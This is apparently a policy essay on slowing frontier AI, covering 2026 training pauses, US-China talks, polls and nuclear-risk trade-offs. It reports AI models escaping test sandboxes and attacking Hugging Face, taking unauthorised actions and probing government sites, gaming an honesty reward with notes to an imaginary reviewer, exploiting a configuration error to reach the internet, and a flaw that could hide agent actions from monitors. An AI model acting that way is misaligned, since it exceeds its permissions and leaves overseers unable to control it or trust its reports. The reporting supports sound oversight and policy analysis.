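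Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accepts that the company is responsible for putting safety before speed in its own work. It argues that slowing the whole industry requires companies and governments to coordinate, and says Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this as soon as possible. "Lawful" probably refers to antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

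The companies were asking government to organise a slowdown, but some state lawmakers wanted the companies to do it themselves. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a mutual pacing framework immediately.

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies first let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry then coordinate its pace, and that countries then cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. An agreement to slow down would need such evaluators, but they would not slow development by themselves. The second and third steps would slow it, but they depend on rivals agreeing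 to them.

### A government order and several company pauses

The US government showed in June how quickly it can restrict a finished model. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safety filters and was meant for the general public. Because the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, the company switched both models off for every customer. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast, called the directive the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

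The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to an Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and open legal process. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new releases.

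The Commerce Department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later, according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test future models before release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures. The directive did not stop Anthropic from training new models, but it could have slowed the company's research by keeping foreign employees away from its best models.

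The summer's training pauses were the companies' own decisions. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. This second pause lasted two weeks and was partly a response to early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the most dangerous level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

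Fortune (2026) reported that other research and product work continued. OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

Anthropic had its own incidents, in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Nolan (2026), a Fortune reporter, wrote that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. But Anthropic says that it paused only the higher-risk RL environments (the practice tasks and simulated systems that models train in) and that most RL was running again by the end of August. It also suspended cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

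Earlier in the year, Anthropic had accepted some delays without pressure from a public scandal. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month after finding that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or punished a model's private reasoning, which could teach the model to hide its thinking. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, but Anthropic says most of that effort came before July.

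OpenAI paused training again in September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that the company announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. A later Reuters story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attributes the pause instead to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The second explanation fits the dates better. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause started about 20 September, several days before the disclosure about federal websites.

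| What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A way around Fable's safeguards | US government | 12 June to 1 July for Fable | Commerce Department lifted the controls |
| OpenAI's RL training of models intended for release | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber ability | OpenAI | Two weeks | Better isolation and monitoring |
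| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | The same | OpenAI | Until 28 August | OpenAI's decision, after smaller runs and safety checks |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Unauthorised actions during cyber tests | Anthropic | Several weeks, and longer for some | A new automatic monitor, with manual review for some |
| RL training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI | 11 days, to 1 October | Security fixes and tests |

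### What a few weeks can show

A frontier company can evidently stop some of its most valuable work at short notice and restart it piece by piece. OpenAI reviewed its suspended jobs one at a time to decide which were safe to resume, so it must have fairly detailed records of what its research computers do. Inspectors enforcing an agreement would need similar records. Both companies also acted without waiting for a rival to do the same, contrary to what a simple prisoner's dilemma predicts.

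But the delays were too short to test whether either company would give up its place in the race. In the earlier worked example, effective compute grew 15x a year. At that rate, two weeks of growth is worth a factor of

15^(14/365) ≈ 1.11,

while the six months that the 2023 letter asked for would be worth a factor of about 3.9. A setback of around 11% hardly matters against a rival that is months behind. The real loss was probably smaller, since other research continued. The companies also kept their products on sale, so customers kept paying for the next round of chips.

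OpenAI's lasting changes may slow it more than either pause did. It estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Suppose that this applied to all the compute used for training. OpenAI would then need 1.2 times as many chips for the same work, and with training compute growing 5x a year, making up the difference would take

ln(1.2) / ln(5) ≈ 0.11 years, or about six weeks.

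This is an upper limit, because the monitoring covers only part of the work. It suggests that permanent safety rules, which get less attention than a pause, could delay AI by a similar amount.

All the training pauses were also responses to problems that engineers knew how to work on. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training. There would be no comparable test for ending a pause meant to last until superintelligence is safe.

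The pauses also involved little outside checking. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so a rival that had paused in return could have stayed paused for three weeks while OpenAI trained. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, reported on a trial review they had carried out earlier in the year, which found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes.

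More company pauses seem likely. OpenAI said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed and new problems emerged. It has also promised to slow or stop development if it can't adequately safeguard a system and the risk is unacceptable. But OpenAI would decide what counts as unacceptable, and it could change its promise, as Anthropic changed its own in February.

### Washington and Beijing

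President Trump cites America's lead in AI as a reason not to slow down. In September he told reporters that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", and that others wanted to stop its progress because it was far ahead of China. He has since called AI "almost completely good", while accepting that it has some bad elements that people must watch. He opposes any global regulation that would control or stifle it.

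His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has cited the same lead to explain why the two countries can talk. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that he said in May that the United States would not be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. On this reasoning, the American government sees no need to stop while it is ahead and would be less willing to negotiate if it fell behind. The MIRI draft and Plan A would both need American leaders to think differently, perhaps because they had come to fear the technology more than they feared China.

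Chinese leaders speak more favourably about controlling AI. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody could accelerate with confidence unless the brakes worked. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and common safety standards. But a month later it adopted a plan for AI agents and devices to exceed 70% adoption in key parts of the economy by 2027. China has supported international rules for AI but has not proposed a limit on its own frontier training.

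Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. On 10 November, Bessent said a new dialogue would also let the two countries exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had still not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

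The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on the sidelines of a summit held on 18 and 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. The US broadcaster VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed in writing that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, but without a text it is unclear what "involved" requires, or whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds would count.

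None of these steps limits either country's freedom to build larger data centres or train more capable AI systems. The channel would carry warnings after something had gone wrong, the dialogue would share ways of testing models that companies had already trained, and the Shenzhen understanding concerns how armed forces use AI. American restrictions on chip sales do hold back Chinese developers, but they are meant to preserve the American lead, and Washington has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips.

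The agreements could still make a later pause easier to negotiate. Officials who exchange testing methods would learn what the other side considers dangerous, and they could use a working channel to raise suspected violations. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. That agreement limited no weapons, but within two months they had signed the treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They had already been negotiating over tests for years, however, whereas the United States and China have not begun talks on limiting AI.

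### Voters and Congress

In polls, Americans generally favour slowing AI down, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2023, soon after the first open letter, the polling company YouGov found much more support for a six-month pause than did Rethink Priorities, a research group that described the proposal more neutrally. Two 2025 surveys, one by Gallup and one by the Future of Life Institute, asked about conditions for developing AI rather than a fixed-length pause.

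| Poll of US adults | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Whether they would support a pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
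| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |

The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions, and the institute that paid for the poll also campaigns for a ban. None of the pollsters asked whether the United States should stop if China carried on, or how much people would pay for a delay. Support might fall once opponents raised those points. All four polls predate the incidents of 2026, which could have increased support.

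A few members of Congress have asked for a stop. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, mainly because of their effects on jobs and who holds power. That would restrict compute in the United States, but companies could build them abroad and keep improving their methods.

In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, went further, writing that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubted that people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Wang also rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and Plan A ends in roughly such a handover. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by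 then will lapse.

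## Does racing or pausing carry more risk of nuclear war?

Either course could make nuclear war more likely, and nobody has the data to show which would add more risk. Racing looks worse if a country would rather fight than let a rival gain a permanent lead. Pausing looks worse if enforcing it leads nuclear-armed states to attack each other's data centres, or if it delays advanced AI that would have ended the danger of nuclear war. Any added risk would come on top of the ordinary risk of nuclear war, which has little to do with AI.

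### How likely is nuclear war?

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the largest survey of nuclear experts. The survey asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter saying 1% or less and another quarter saying 18.5% or more.

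If the risk is the same every year, a chance P over n years corresponds to a yearly risk of

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A 5% chance over about 21 years comes to 0.24% a year. If the annual chance is p, the chance of at least one such war in ten extra years is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. At 1% a year, that is about 9.6%. The table applies the same calculations to several surveys, including two older ones that Williams and colleagues collected.

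| Who answered | Event | Chance given | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median security expert, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% | 20% |
| Expert at the 75th percentile, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 18.5% | 1.0% | 9.3% |
| Median member of the US public, 2024 | The same | 10% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Median expert, 2024 | The same | 5% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
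| Median expert, 2022 | Death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| Median superforecaster, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. A single terrorist bomb would have counted in 2005 but not in 2022. No nuclear attack occurred in the ten years after 2005, which is easily consistent with a forecast of 20%. The more worried experts put the chance of a war that kills more than 10 million people at about 1% a year, roughly four times the median.

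None of these figures deserves much confidence. Williams and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for forecasters' skill concerns questions that resolve within six months, and that some earlier forecasts of catastrophes differed by several orders of magnitude. Few of their participants came from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East.

A newer survey looks more reassuring, but it measures how many people expect nuclear use, not how likely they think it is. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, report that 22% of 447 strategists expected somebody to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, down from 48% a year earlier. If every respondent had put the chance at 20%, none would have said they expected it.

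Both surveys took place before New START expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year without inspections. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he apparently did not reply before the deadline. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told the Carnegie Corporation of New York that the United States and Russia had no major limits on each other's arsenals for the first time in about 50 years.

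### Why a race could lead to war

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (June 2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that the risk of nuclear war will rise as AI begins to automate scientific research. He starts from the question of why rational states go to war, which the political scientist James Fearon studied. War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful deal should always leave both better off. One of Fearon's explanations is the commitment problem, in which states can't trust a promise that the other side will later have no reason to keep.

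Suppose a country losing the AI race rates its present position at 50 out of 100 and expects that fighting now would leave it at 20 (these numbers are invented). The leader offers it a deal worth 40, which both would prefer to war. But once the leader has overwhelming AI, it could break the deal and leave the country at 5 without fear of punishment. If the country expects this, it will fight while it can still get 20. A country with a small lead might attack out of the same fear, to stop a competitor from overtaking it.

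Today states mostly keep their promises because they will have to deal with each other again and because a cheated state can retaliate. Cotton-Barratt thinks a sudden, lasting lead could remove that restraint.

Secrecy would make this worse. If laboratories produced new weapons every few months, each government would know less about what the other had, and one might attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to pull ahead. Leaders under stress, with no similar crisis to learn from, could also make mistakes. A dictator who expected AI to keep him in power without human supporters might worry less about how unpopular a war would be.

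Cotton-Barratt makes a simple argument for concern, though he doesn't estimate the total risk. Someone who knew nothing about the details might think that rapid AI progress was as likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war to a tenth as to multiply it by ten. The average of those two outcomes is about five times the present risk, because a low risk has little room to fall.

His argument explains war in general better than it explains nuclear war. In the example, a nuclear war would leave the weaker country with much less than 20, so it would start one only if its leaders thought domination was about as bad as destruction. A more plausible path to nuclear war is a limited attack on data centres or chip factories that escalates. Taiwan is an obvious place for this to happen. In the 2024 survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion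 would make a nuclear catastrophe 2.3 times as likely. An AI race would give both countries another reason to care who controls the island's chip factories.

### Could AI stop a country from retaliating?

The fear of permanent domination depends partly on whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. A country with nuclear weapons deters attack through its second-strike capability, the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. An attacker would have much less to fear if it could destroy all of that country's weapons at once, cut them off from their commanders or shoot down the country's missiles.

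Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that AI probably won't make this possible (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 2026). They said AI could combine data from thousands of sensors to look for submarines, but seawater blocks radar and the ocean is noisy. Trucks that carry missiles can hide under netting and in tunnels, or travel among decoys. Missile defence is expensive because a decoy costs less than the interceptor fired at it.

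An attacker would also have to succeed against every weapon at the same moment. If it had a 95% chance of sinking each of ten submarines, and each result were independent, its chance of sinking them all would be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

One surviving submarine could still destroy many cities. Nobody could rehearse the attack against the real target either, so a president would have to rely on the AI's estimate of the attack's chances of success.

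Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider cyberattacks the most plausible danger. An attack on communications might delay an order to retaliate long enough for the attacker to find more of the weapons. But some countries have planned for this. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells them what to do if the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, that could help launch its missiles after its leaders died.

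This is a good argument that no sensible government would launch such an attack. It is less reassuring about a race, because a country can become dangerous just by fearing that it will lose its deterrent. Winter-Levy notes that rivals might not be able to see how much the United States was using AI to analyse intelligence. If AI improved faster than a country could adapt, its leaders might be unsure for a time that their missiles were safe, and might prepare to launch them on less warning.

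The 2024 survey offers some support for the calmer view. The median participant's estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe would not change if missile submarines became easier to detect by 2030. But that question covered only one part of an arsenal, not an AI system that could search for all of it at once.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider both the possibility that deterrence survives AGI and the possibility that it doesn't. If it survives, the first country to build AGI won't rule the world, because others can still threaten to destroy it. But that country could win more conventional wars where its rivals would not risk a nuclear exchange. There might be more fighting overall without a much higher risk of nuclear war.

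If AGI threatens deterrence, countries would take desperate steps to protect their arsenals, whichever country led in AI. A government that feared assassination by drone might let more officers order a launch. Others might build systems that fire automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling the order. A weak country could threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. Each of these steps would make the country harder to disarm but would also raise the risk of accidental war.

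This argument undermines much of the case for racing, because either winning is worth less than leaders think or competing to win is extremely dangerous. The argument might also calm the country that is behind, if its leaders came to believe that nuclear weapons would still protect them.

Specialists expect AI to affect the risk of nuclear war but don't agree on how. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 76% of 42 experts on nuclear and similar weapons thought that AI would affect deterrence or strategic stability, but the figure doesn't show how many expected it to make war more likely. Wrong or ambiguous advice from AI was among the top three dangers for 62% of them, and the same share chose people trusting machines too much when time was short. Both could happen with today's systems, so a pause on building more capable AI would not remove them,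 although less competition might make armed forces slower to rely on AI.

### Enforcing a pause

A pause would reduce the fear of a sudden breakthrough, but it would have to be enforced against countries that broke the rules. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft by Scher and his colleagues, members could escalate from sanctions and visa bans to disrupting a project directly. Scher and his colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough either to bring other AI developers into the agreement or to suppress their work. They also argue that a halt would make war less likely, because it would hold back AI that could undermine deterrence and tempt states to strike first.

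Yudkowsky made a blunter case for force in *Time* magazine in March 2023, writing that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large AI training runs. He later stressed that he was not proposing first use of nuclear weapons. His view follows from his belief that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, while even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Someone who put the risk from AI at 1% would have much less reason to accept any added risk of nuclear war, and would also want to know whether threats of force would stop the training runs.

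The danger of enforcing a pause would depend heavily on which country broke the rules. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and neither attack led to nuclear war, because neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. Even so, Iraq expanded its secret nuclear programme after the 1981 attack. Attacking a nuclear-armed country would be far more dangerous. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first nuclear test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered it in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, but neither country went ahead.

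The countries most able to build superintelligence in secret are also nuclear powers. If the United States or China cheated, the other would have to choose between attacking a nuclear-armed rival and letting the agreement fail. A cheat might guess that its rival would back down, and if it guessed wrong, the two could end up fighting. In the 2024 survey, the median expert thought that fighting between the United States and China with more than 500 deaths in a year would make a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 about 1.8 times as likely, which would raise a 5% risk to 9%. Only 36 experts answered, and they may have been thinking of a war over Taiwan rather than an attack on a data centre.

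Even without an agreement, a country that feared its rival's AI could attack. An agreement might make an attack less likely, because inspectors could clear up a false suspicion and the two governments would have agreed on which projects were forbidden. But a government that had publicly promised to punish cheating might feel obliged to act when it would otherwise have waited.

### Deterrence by sabotage

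Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think threats of this kind could keep the peace without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang joined Meta a few months after their proposal appeared. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which no great power tries to gain control over the others because each expects its rivals to sabotage any project that seems about to succeed. They think states are already in this situation, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect.

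A country might begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and bomb the building only as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to tell each other in advance what would provoke each response. They also suggest that countries build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

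The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. Critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, doubt that the comparison holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody knows which training run will lead to superintelligence, so a government could easily act too early or too late. It might not see the decisive project at all, especially if progress came from better methods instead of a larger data centre. Sabotage may also do no more than delay a project, whereas a country that launched a nuclear attack could expect to be destroyed.

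A defender of MAIM can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty that an attack will come, since a company might not spend $100 billion on a data centre that a rival could ruin, even if it thought an attack unlikely. That seems right for the largest projects, but the threat would also give each country a reason to hide its work, harden its data centres or finish before anyone noticed. MAIM would probably work best with inspections, which would make it much like the enforcement section of a pause agreement. A country that could check its rival's data centres would have less reason to attack them on suspicion.

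### Is advanced AI a way out of nuclear danger?

Arturo Macías, who has written about AI and nuclear risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks waiting may be the greater danger. He argues that people will not avoid nuclear war forever in a world of armed, rival states, and that advanced AI may be the way to escape that situation. Even a small yearly risk becomes large over time. At 1% a year, the chance of a nuclear war within a century is 63%. At the 0.24% a year implied by the median expert estimate in 2024, it is about 21%.

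Delaying superintelligence prolongs the world's exposure to nuclear war only to the extent that superintelligence would reduce the risk. Suppose a pause moves superintelligence from 2035 to 2045. If superintelligence would have made nuclear war impossible, the pause exposes the world to ten more years of risk. If it would have halved the risk, the pause adds half as much. If it would have changed nothing, those ten years are equally dangerous with or without the pause.

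AI might help prevent nuclear war in several ways. It could make missile defences nearly perfect, although Winter-Levy and Lalwani's arguments against a successful first strike apply equally here. It could let one country disarm all the others, but Cotton-Barratt expects rivals to fight to prevent that. He is more hopeful about AI inspectors that could confirm a country had given up its weapons without revealing its other secrets, and about AI arbiters that both sides trusted to enforce a treaty. He warns that trustworthy versions of these tools will probably arrive after the risk has risen. Some of them may not need superintelligence, so developers could build them during a pause.

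Macías also thinks that no open society would survive a nuclear war, and that one nuclear war would lead to others. If he is right, avoiding even a few per cent of extra risk would matter a great deal. But several stable democracies are far from any likely target, so his first claim is too sweeping even for a very large war.

### Which assumptions decide the answer?

These arguments can be combined by comparing a race with a pause over 20 years, assuming an ordinary yearly risk of nuclear war of 0.24%. A five-year period of very rapid AI progress starts immediately in the race and ten years later with the pause. Except where noted in the table, AI is assumed to end the danger of nuclear war after those five years. All numbers other than the 0.24% are invented, though the fivefold increase matches the average from Cotton-Barratt's argument.

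| Assumption | Chance of nuclear war with a race | Chance with a pause | Riskier course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI progress adds no risk | 1.2% | 3.5% | Pausing |
| Rapid progress multiplies the yearly risk by five in a race, but only by two after a pause | 5.9% | 4.7% | Racing |
| The same, but enforcement doubles the yearly risk during the pause | 5.9% | 7.0% | Pausing |
| Rapid progress multiplies the yearly risk by five either way | 5.9% | 8.1% | Pausing |
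| Rapid progress multiplies the yearly risk by five in a race and by two after a pause, but AI never removes the ordinary risk | 9.2% | 5.8% | Racing |

If AI ends the danger of nuclear war, a ten-year pause adds ten years of ordinary risk. To make up for this, the pause has to make the five dangerous years less dangerous. Lowering their risk multiplier by one saves five years of ordinary risk, so the pause must lower it by more than two, for example from five to below three. This threshold hardly depends on the level of ordinary risk, because doubling that level roughly doubles both the risk added and the risk saved. The dispute between the median expert and the median superforecaster therefore matters less here than whether ten years would make the great powers trust each other more.

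If AI would not end the danger of nuclear war, delaying it by ten years adds no risk by itself. A pause is then safer if it reduces the risk in the later period by more than enforcing the pause adds.

The fourth row describes a failed pause, in which the countries wait ten years, distrust each other as much as before, and then race anyway. Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would help, but calls temporary pauses "more fraught" for this reason. Progress could be even faster afterward, or one country could use the pause to work in secret. He still thinks a well-timed pause could help if people used it to reach a common understanding of the strategic situation. With or without a pause, he wants states to work out early how to share power over AI. Sharing only the wealth might not be enough, since many people and institutions value power for its own sake.

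Governments could also make either course safer by reducing the ordinary risk of nuclear war. Williams and colleagues asked about six measures, including a secure emergency network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, reviews of how a launch could happen by mistake, and limits on risky AI in nuclear command systems. The median expert thought all six together would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and the median superforecaster expected them to cut it by 42%. At half the ordinary risk, ten extra years of waiting would add a risk of about 1.2% instead of 2.4%. The emergency network was the most promising single measure, but the median expert gave it only a 15% chance of being built, or 25% if a nonprofit had $500 million to campaign for it.
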